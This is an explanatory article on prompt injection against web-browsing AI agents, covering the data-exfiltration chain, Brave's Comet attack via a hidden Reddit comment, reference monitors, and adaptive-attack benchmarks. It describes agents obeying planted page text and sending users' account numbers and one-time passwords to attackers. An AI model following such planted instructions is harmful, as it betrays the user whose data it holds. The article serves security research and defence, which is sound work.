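# Deterministic and probabilistic safety for AI agents that hold private data and browse the web

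## How can a web page steal private data through an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a calendar, to carry out tasks for a person. Several companies now offer web browsers with an agent built in. The user can ask the agent to summarize the current page or book a flight to London. The agent can open pages, fill in forms and use accounts where the user is already logged in.

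An agent that browses the web for a user often needs the user's private data, and it also has to read pages that strangers wrote. A stranger can plant instructions in a page, and the agent may follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A successful attack can make the agent send the user's data somewhere the attacker can read it, which is called exfiltration.

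### What happens inside an agent

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Images are also converted to tokens, according to Willison's *How coding agents work*. To do anything other than write text, the model makes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the "fetch" tool and the address of a web page. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only writes the request. Other code runs it and adds the result to the conversation as further input. The model then makes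 another call or writes its final answer.

The model keeps no memory between these steps, so the software around it resends the full history each time: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call and result. If one result was a bank record and the next was a web page, both are in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

Developers try to keep the parts of the model's input distinct with role tags, which mark each passage as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tool tag is meant to mark outside content, which the model should take into account but never obey. But the model receives the tags and the text they mark together in one stream, and nothing outside the model enforces the tags.

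### Alice's account number

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a simple example of the theft, in which the attacker's text arrives in an email. The version below replaces the email with a web page.

1. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a web page.
2. In the course of the task the assistant looks up her private account number, which thereby enters the stream of tokens.
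3. The assistant fetches the page. Somewhere in the text, the attacker has planted an instruction to open an address on the attacker's own site, with the account number written into the address.
4. The model obeys. Its next output is a tool call that requests this address, number included.
5. The software runs the call as it would run any other, and the request reaches the attacker's server.

The assistant can then finish the summary, and Alice gets what she asked for.

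The fifth step can leak private data even though the assistant only opens a page and posts nothing. Any text the agent puts after the site's name in a web address goes to the server with the request. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker can read the data in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background when the software loads an image or previews a link.

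The problem is harder with web pages than with emails. An assistant that summarises emails could work without web access, so Alice would lose nothing if its fetch tool were removed. An assistant that summarises web pages has to fetch them, and in a simple design the tool it uses to do so can also send the number out.

The theft succeeds only if the planted text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the number is sent to the attacker. A defender can try to block any of these steps.

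Stopping the theft at the reading stage means keeping the attacker's text away from the model. Restricting the agent to a list of reputable sites only partly achieves this. *AI Injection Attacks* (Lawrence, 2025), which draws on experience of browser security at Microsoft, notes that such sites also carry comments, advertisements and snippets written by outsiders.

To stop an agent from obeying instructions planted in a web page, a defender depends on the model's behaviour, which varies. The same model can respond differently to the same text, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or tell it to in their own prompt, but Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, doubts that anyone could be confident of such protection working every time.

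The sending stage is different because the model does not send anything itself. It writes a request, and ordinary code determines whether the request runs. If that code blocks requests to the attacker's address, the number is not sent there, even if the planted text fully controls the model.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Many people now also use the term when a user talks a chatbot into breaking its maker's rules, but Willison calls that jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, and the attack often does no more than embarrass the company that made the model. In a prompt injection, a user like Alice is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who may never have used her agent.

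Computer security has long called a program in the assistant's position a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operating system allowed it to write to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one user gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

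Every check had worked as intended, and no one had broken in. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sets of permissions, one from the user who ran it and one from the company, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately has.

Alice's assistant fits the description because she has allowed it to read her account number and open web pages. An attacker without her permission or password can plant text in a web page that directs the assistant to use its access for the attacker's purpose.

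Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to have the user hand over a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies one file and grants the right to write to it, so a user without rights over the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. David C is less hopeful about language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The article calls these models "inherently confusable" because they do not distinguish instructions from data, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

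### The lethal trifecta

The theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have created), and can communicate with the outside world. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

Willison (2025) argues in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, and that removing any one of the three is enough to prevent the attack. Removing each in turn from Alice's assistant shows why. If the assistant can't access her account number or anything else private, the planted instruction can still send it to the attacker's site, but it has no private data to leak. If it has the number and the open web but reads only text that Alice wrote, the attacker can't get an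 instruction to the model. If it has the number and reads the hostile page but can't send anything out, the attacker may be able to spoil the summary but can't obtain the number.

That conclusion applies only to data theft, as Willison acknowledges. An agent with only two of the three capabilities is safer from exfiltration, but if it can delete files or spend money, it could still do serious damage on an attacker's instructions.

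It is also easy to combine all three without noticing. An email account is enough, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. Willison's talk includes a case reported by the security company Invariant Labs. A single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, let an agent read public comments, open private projects and publish changes. The researchers planted a request in a public comment, and the agent published descriptions of the user's private projects.

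People want agents for tasks that use all of these capabilities, which makes it difficult to protect data by removing some of them. Lawrence's example is a request to book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a reminder to the user's wife. An agent without access to the user's data and accounts would be hard to exploit, but it could not do any of that.

### Brave's demonstration against Comet

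In the summer of 2025, the browser company Brave tested Comet, a browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the test. Brave put instructions in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user opened the post, clicked Comet's button to summarise the page, and did nothing further. The agent read the hidden comment along with the rest of the page and followed its instructions. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address. It then began a login to Perplexity with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time password. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the password, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the original comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the user's Perplexity account.

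The agent here had all three capabilities, since it could use the user's logged-in accounts, read the stranger's comment and post a reply. The data left through Reddit itself, so a rule against contacting unfamiliar sites would not have stopped it. The browser's standard protections didn't help either. The same-origin policy prevents a page on one site from reading what the user has open on another, but it doesn't block the user from moving between sites, and Comet's agent did this with the user's own privileges.

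Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own agent at the time, so its account calls for some care, but Perplexity did not dispute the flaw. It acknowledged the report within two days and issued a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its account a week later, then added a note that further testing had shown the fix was still not complete. Perplexity's head of communications told the press that the company had fixed the vulnerability, as PPC Land reported, but two months after the August fix Brave found that Comet could also be attacked through text in screenshots. Other AI browsers were vulnerable too. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six of the AI browser tools it tested to leak data, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026).

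These were researchers' tests, and criminals seem to have lagged behind them. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for known patterns of prompt injection. Most of the results were pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions for a business, or notes asking AI systems to stay away. A few pages made crude attempts to steal data. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the search could only find phrasings Google already knew, and the archive leaves out most social media, the kind of site where Brave put its comment.

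Perplexity's repairs addressed the attacks that Brave had reported, and better training may make models obey planted text less often. But neither would guarantee that an attacker can't use the next page Alice asks about to steal her account number. Can the makers of an agent like hers prevent the theft whatever an attacker writes, or can they only make it rarer?

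## What do security engineers mean by a guarantee, and what by reduced risk?

Security engineers distinguish deterministic guarantees from probabilistic defences in a system like Alice's assistant. A deterministic guarantee is a claim that, given listed assumptions, a bad outcome cannot happen whatever input the attacker chooses. It usually depends on a runtime monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. A probabilistic defence, such as training a model to ignore planted instructions, makes attacks succeed less often but rules none out.

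In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) prefers deterministic defences because they provide "hard guarantees", but concedes that such defences are not always available. For example, nobody has a deterministic way to detect prompt injection.

### What each claim states, and what would refute it

Alice might want a guarantee that her account number never reaches any server except her bank's, whatever a web page contains and whatever the model writes after reading it. The assumptions might be that every request passes through the monitor and that the monitor's code is correct. In general form, with x for the attacker's input and r for the random choices the model makes:

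*If the assumptions hold, then for every x and every r, the bad event does not occur.*

A probabilistic claim comes from a test. Someone collects n attacks, runs the agent against them and counts the k that work. The attack success rate is p = k/n:

*Against these attacks, the bad event occurred at rate p.*

The guarantee is false if even one page can make the assistant leak the number while all the assumptions hold. Proving the guarantee requires an argument about the code, because no number of failed attacks is enough. The assumptions matter as much as the promise, since the number can also leak when one of them is false. For example, if the browser sends a request that bypasses the monitor, the guarantee remains true as stated, but Alice's number has still leaked.

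A measured attack success rate of 1% allows for some successes, so one successful attack does not refute it. To refute it, someone would have to repeat the test and get a clearly different count. If a new kind of attack works nine times in ten, the old figure is still correct for the attacks tested but useless as a forecast. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, make this criticism of the field's usual tests, which try each defence against attacks written before it existed. Such tests measure resistance to known attacks, but readers have taken the results to show resistance to attackers, who can devise new ones.

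Even a measured attack success rate of 0% is not a guarantee. If n independent attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For the 629 security cases in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, that bound is about 0.5%, and it covers only attacks drawn from the same pool. Narisetty and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with no defence. On office tasks such as reading a calendar, no attack worked in any of three runs. In the case they traced, the model had read the planted text but answered the user's question instead of following it. On tasks in a messaging workspace, 58% of attacks succeeded against the same undefended model.

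### Turning off the randomness

Microsoft's article attributes the uncertainty of probabilistic defences to randomness in the system, such as the step in which a language model picks its next token. A reader could conclude from this that a model without randomness would be safe.

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small technical variations. Narisetty and colleagues ran their experiment at temperature 0, and attacks on the undefended agent still succeeded 25.8% of the time on average.

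At temperature 0, the percentage is the share of test scenarios in which the attack works. It is not the chance that a given attack will work on a given day, because a page that succeeds against the model once will succeed again. This repeatability can help an attacker, who can privately test thousands of pages on a copy of the model and publish one that works.

A guarantee can hold even if the model behaves randomly. If the monitor refuses all requests to unknown sites, none will get through, whatever the model writes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes hardened prompts and detectors as probabilistic defences because they are heuristic, which is a better reason than randomness. They work on the inputs people have tried, but nobody can show that they work on the rest.

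### Rules that a model wrote

A monitor can apply its rules without error and still have the wrong rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that holds a list of the tool calls an agent may make, down to details such as who may receive a message. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the list and blocks any that does not match. This check is deterministic, but the list is written by a language model, which drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent reads emails, web pages and other results, some of which an attacker may have written.

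Progent limits the damage with a second deterministic check. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, determines whether a proposed change would permit anything the current list forbids. If not, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval, which the developer can leave to a person, always refuse or grant automatically.

Shi and colleagues can prove that an attack on an agent using Progent cannot widen the agent's permissions without approval. This does not rule out data leaks, because the model may have drafted too broad a list of permissions at the start, or the approver may accept a harmful change. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the attacks that still succeeded are consistent with the proof.

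### Leaks, false answers and unwanted purchases

A guarantee against exfiltration would not stop a hostile page from making Alice's assistant book the wrong flight. Microsoft treats data theft and unintended actions as separate harms. One of its examples of an unintended action is an assistant sending fraudulent links to the user's colleagues from the user's account. Controlling an agent's actions also doesn't protect the text it writes. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, which a person may then act on.

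Proofs about agents include explicit limits of this kind. Dongol proves results about leaks but excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, as well as side channels, which are indirect signals such as the time a task takes.

An agent protected against unwanted actions can still leak private data. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a design in which an attacker cannot add any action to the agent's plan. The attacker's text can still influence an answer that the agent computes from secrets, and an action already in the plan can then send that answer out.

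### Parameterised queries

The best-known guarantee against an injection attack is the fix for SQL injection. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended value early, and the database reads the rest of the text as part of the command.

With a parameterised query, the website sends the database a command with a blank where the visitor's input belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the blank, so nothing the visitor typed can change that structure. David C stresses that this holds regardless of the input. The database does not have to recognise an attack, and nobody has to keep a list of dangerous phrases.

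Engineers dealt with several related weaknesses in the same way. For instance, they stopped many attacks that smuggle code into a program's memory by marking the regions that hold data so that the processor won't run anything stored there. Narisetty and colleagues summarise the history as one in which structural defences won out over detection.

The guarantee depends on programmers using parameterised queries everywhere, and for years many did not. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, accepts that mistakes still let attacks through, but argues that a programmer who finds one knows how to fix it and can be certain that the fix works.

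Parameterised queries depend on the grammar of SQL, which lets the database separate commands from values. English has no such grammar, so the same fix does not work for the text a language model reads. But the model's tool calls have a fixed format, which ordinary code can check.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every request in one place is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson found that existing systems gave some protection against accidents but virtually none against a user who deliberately tried to get around the controls. Their operating systems had 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code could reach any part of the memory. A flaw almost anywhere could therefore give an attacker access to everything,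 and there was too much code for anyone to check.

Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. He required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough that people can analyse and test it to be sure it is correct.

For Alice's assistant, this means that the model must be unable to change the monitor's rules, every tool call must go through the monitor, and the monitor's code must be short enough to check. A second language model that screens the first one's requests fails the last condition. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. The paper compares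 such a monitor to memory protection that works only some of the time.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can meet all of Anderson's conditions and still be unable to enforce the rule its owner wants. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only under these conditions:

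- The rule must judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, a technical term for any rule that a specified bad thing never happens.

Schneider's first worked example forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" as soon as the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program on any attempt to send. The same design can protect an agent that reads untrusted pages. Under this kind of rule, called a fence, the monitor removes the agent's ability to send messages once the agent has read an untrusted page.

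"No private information leaks" is not a safety property. Suppose an attacker gets Alice's assistant to open one harmless page if the first digit of her account number is even and another if it is odd. A record of the run shows only that the assistant opened a harmless page. A monitor that checks only this run cannot determine whether it leaked anything, because that depends on which page the assistant would have opened if the number had been different.

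Schneider concludes that no monitor of this type can block all leaks and nothing else. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents all leaks, such as a ban on sending anything after a certain point, but that rule also blocks many harmless actions. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every run is perfectly secure but useless. This method therefore involves some loss of usefulness, however well it is implemented.

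The ban also has to cover every way of sending data. Schneider warns that some may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Even loading an image can send data from a browsing agent.

### Cryptography: a guarantee with a probability in it

Cryptographers give guarantees that include a chance of failure. A typical secret key is a string of 128 bits, and an attacker who guesses one at random is right with probability 2^-128, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second for two weeks would test about 2^80 keys and have a 2^-48 chance of finding the right one, or roughly 1 in 280 trillion.

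Engineers treat this as a hard guarantee because of the form of the claim:

*For every attacker with computing budget t, the probability of success is at most ε.*

A guarantee counts as hard if it applies to every attacker within the assumed resource limits, including unknown attackers and those who use untried methods. The probability of a successful attack need not be exactly zero. A measured attack success rate covers only the attacks in the test.

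In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) explain that cryptographers call a system secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage. Cryptographers then prove that anyone who could break the system could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem, so the guarantee assumes that this problem is hard. Before this method existed, people considered a cipher secure until someone broke it, and Villa and colleagues want to move AI security past that stage. Nobody can yet prove a similar bound on how often a model will follow planted instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the assurance from training as conditional and statistical, because it varies with the inputs and the context.

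### Failure rates in industry and nuclear power

Other engineers accept much larger chances of failure and still call their systems safe. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as those that close a valve when pipeline pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*). At level 1, the lowest, a system may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times it is needed. At level 4, which railway signalling often requires, it may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times. Engineers choose the level that reduces the risk to a tolerable one, which the standard's publisher, IEC (2022), defines as the risk that people accept in a given context based on society's current values.

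Nuclear regulation uses both approaches. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements call for a deterministic analysis, in which engineers make pessimistic assumptions about each accident on a list, such as a broken cooling pipe, and show that the reactor stays within its limits. The requirements also call for a probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor. "Deterministic" has a narrower meaning here than in computer security, because the analysis covers only the listed accidents, not everything an attacker might try.

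An AI company cannot set a tolerable rate for leaks in the same way, because failure rates suit faults that arise by chance, such as wear in a valve. Even IEC 61508 applies its rates only to random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes methods of design and checking, including mathematical proof. A programming error causes a failure every time the triggering input arrives. An attacker searches for that input, so a fault that would almost never matter by accident can matter on the first day. For sabotage, nuclear regulators specify the attackers that a plant must withstand rather than rely on a failure rate.

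Safety engineers also multiply failure rates when faults are independent, so two valves that each fail once in 100 times will fail together once in 10,000 times. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks do not combine so well, because an attacker can keep rewording a text until it passes both. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026) simulated an attacker who keeps adapting. Every combination of model-based filters and prompts eventually failed completely, while a monitor that limited the agent to its task still blocked all severe actions. The simulation assumed that the filters and prompts wear down under repeated attack, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it.

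### Is 95% a failing grade?

Sellers of filters against prompt injection often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that "very much a failing grade" in web application security. In 2022 he had argued that even 99% was no good, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% until they find it. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker needs to find only one text that passes and can then use it on everyone the filter protects.

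Much of security already works by reducing risk without eliminating it. Spam filters let some spam through, and banks miss some fraud. Microsoft compares its approach to the layers of protection in ordinary software. One of these, address space layout randomisation, puts parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker has to guess where they are. Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic defences, a strategy known as defence in depth. David C also treats prompt injection as a risk to manage, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

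These comparisons only partly fit Alice's case. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, and a bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can take back private data once an attacker has read it. Banks also learn from fraud their customers report, whereas Alice may never find out about the leak. In address randomisation, the attacker's odds depend on guessing a secret number that the computer picks afresh, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. An attacker who rehearses against a copy of a language model faces neither obstacle.

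Willison accepts that 95% may be good enough for some applications, so the dispute is mainly about agents that hold something valuable. Even for those agents, a probabilistic defence can protect against harms that a guarantee doesn't cover. A monitor might make it impossible for the agent to send out Alice's account number, but if a page tries to insert a false claim into her summary, she still depends on the model to resist it.

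## How far can training and filters reduce the risk?

The makers of Alice's assistant can train the model to ignore planted instructions, mark text that strangers wrote, and add detectors that inspect what the model reads and does. These probabilistic defences improved a great deal between late 2025 and late 2026. But even for the same model, published attack success rates can differ by tens of percentage points, depending on how hard the attacker in the test tries.

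### Where each defence acts

Suppose the assistant has looked up Alice's account number and then fetches a page with a planted instruction to send it away.

Developers train the model on tasks in which a page or an email contains planted instructions, and reward it for finishing the user's task without following them. They want it to learn an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools has no authority.

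The practice attacks have to keep getting harder, and people can't write them fast enough. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model, also called GPT-Red, that generates them automatically. OpenAI trained it to attack its other models through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and then used it to train new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures therefore fell by a factor of about 18. However, GPT-Red also generated the attacks in this test, and a model tends to do better against the kind of attacker it trained with.

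Better training can also prevent leaks that no attacker caused. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data it should have kept private in 4.3% of these tests, compared with 14.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving Astra a written policy on when to ask the user first made it less likely to spend money without permission but did not reduce the leaks.

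Software can mark a web page before the text reaches the model, either by wrapping it in tags that label it as data or by altering the text throughout, for instance by putting an unusual symbol between the words. David C cites Microsoft research that found such marks make injection harder. Like role tags, they work only as far as the model has learned to follow them.

A probe, in Anthropic's usage, is a detector that inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. It could catch the hostile page even if the model would have obeyed it. Early probes did little to stop attacks. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic published in late 2025, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the existing safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

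An action classifier inspects each tool call that the model is about to make. Even if the assistant has already followed instructions on a web page, the classifier can still flag a call that puts an account number in a web address when the user only asked for a summary. A runtime monitor checks calls at the same stage but applies fixed rules, whereas a classifier makes a learned judgement that can be wrong. Google's Chrome browser has a comparable check called the alignment critic.

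Anthropic combines probes with an action classifier in auto mode, now the default setting in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic points out that an attack would have to defeat both the probes, which check incoming data, and the classifier, which checks outgoing actions. Because the two layers check different things, they are less likely to miss the same attack than two filters that both read the incoming text, but their failures are still not independent.

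Detectors also raise false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless page in 100, a task that involved 50 harmless pages would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one needless interruption. The developer could make the probe less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

### The NCSC's argument about instructions and data

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a reason to doubt that detection, training or marking can guarantee protection. Databases already distinguish commands from values, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so all three methods try to add one. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

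Nobody has proved that training or filters will stop every attack. A proof needs a reason that applies to every input, as there is for parameterised queries. For a language model, that reason would have to come from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet describe their combined effect well enough. Testing every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different passages of 100 tokens.

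The lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. Every model on the market predicts the next token, but their attack success rates differ widely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for many models, including the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Both models lack that separation, so its absence can't explain the difference.

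A model can learn to treat web pages as data in almost every case, even though nothing forces it to. How close it can get to every case is a question for experiments. This reading fits David C's advice that buyers should distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection and prefer sellers who can explain how they reduce it.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) tested defences against an attacker who knows the defence and has time to look for ways around it.

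The paper covers twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some changed the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text. Others retrained the model, filtered its input, or relied on a check that the attacker didn't know about. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defenses with four kinds of search. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, measures how close each came to working, and revises the best ones.

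- In gradient descent, the attacker has access to the model's internal numbers and calculates which changes to the text would make the desired output more probable.
- In reinforcement learning, another model writes the attacks and receives a reward when one works.
- In random search, a program generates many variations, keeps the most successful and varies those again.
- In human red-teaming, people try to break the defence by hand. More than 500 took part in a competition with cash prizes.

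More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the twelve defences. The attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, such as detailed knowledge of the defence, plenty of computing power and feedback after each attempt. Most of the defences were also research prototypes that Nasr and colleagues tested one at a time, whereas companies combine several. So the results don't imply that 90% of attacks would succeed against a commercial agent, but they do support Narisetty and colleagues' criticism of fixed tests. Anthropic shares that criticism. In its own system card, it cites *The Attacker Moves Second* and warns that such tests can give a false sense of security.

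### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models in competitions and builds tests from the attacks that work. It developed a benchmark for prompt injection with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. In mid-2026, the benchmark had 37 scenarios involving coding, other tool use, and operating a computer through its screen. In each scenario, an attacker plants text intended to cause serious harm, such as the theft of private data or an unwanted payment. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another.

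Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5, the model it replaced. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, so attacks on users of Anthropic's products should succeed less often. Among the other companies' models in the comparison, the best had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on nearly the same attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

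The progress is real, but the benchmark favours the models it compares. People who enter the competitions tailor their attacks to the models used there, and those models then do worse on the benchmark than others. Anthropic therefore leaves them out. This makes the ranking fairer, but it also means that every figure in the comparison, including the one for Fable 5.1, measures how well a model resists attacks that people developed against other models.

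Rates also change when Gray Swan adds attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 at 15 attempts. The September card reported 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Anthropic had also changed the test to have older models answer some requests, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

The December results appeared in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that uses version 2.0 of the benchmark. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, but the leading score of 2.3% is not directly comparable with the 1.0% that Fable 5.1 scored in September.

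The security firm PromptArmor also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has broken Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker gives that model an attack success rate of 2.5%.

### A stronger attacker on the same coding tasks

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves by trial and error with some human guidance. For the coding tests in Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

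| Model (with extended thinking) | Original Shade: successful attempts | Stronger Shade: successful attempts | Stronger Shade against model with probes: successful attempts | Stronger Shade against model with probes: scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
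| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

A stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same tasks. The ranking of the models changed too. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the original attacker, but it did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one.

Probes cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 by four fifths, but in each of its 40 scenarios, at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded.

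Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not as representative of real attacks, because the attacker had already practised on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. David C similarly argues for keeping logs, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed tool calls may reveal it.

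This is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a programmer's risk. It is less reassuring for Alice, because an attacker can rehearse on a separate subscription to the same assistant and leave no failed attempts in her agent's logs.

Coding results don't carry over directly to other work. When Gray Swan used Shade against agents that operate a computer through its screen, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (0.07%), even though the attacker had again practised on the test cases. The rate was the same with and without probes. A very low rate is therefore possible against at least one attacker that optimises.

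### When an older model answers

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded against a different model. Fable has separate filters against misuse, which block requests that appear to involve hacking or dangerous biology. When a filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Users get the same substitution, so Anthropic now includes it in the tests.

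In the coding tests, the cybersecurity filter often sent requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Under the original Shade attack, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable answered. Under the stronger attack, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. This implies that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 handled. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable answered.

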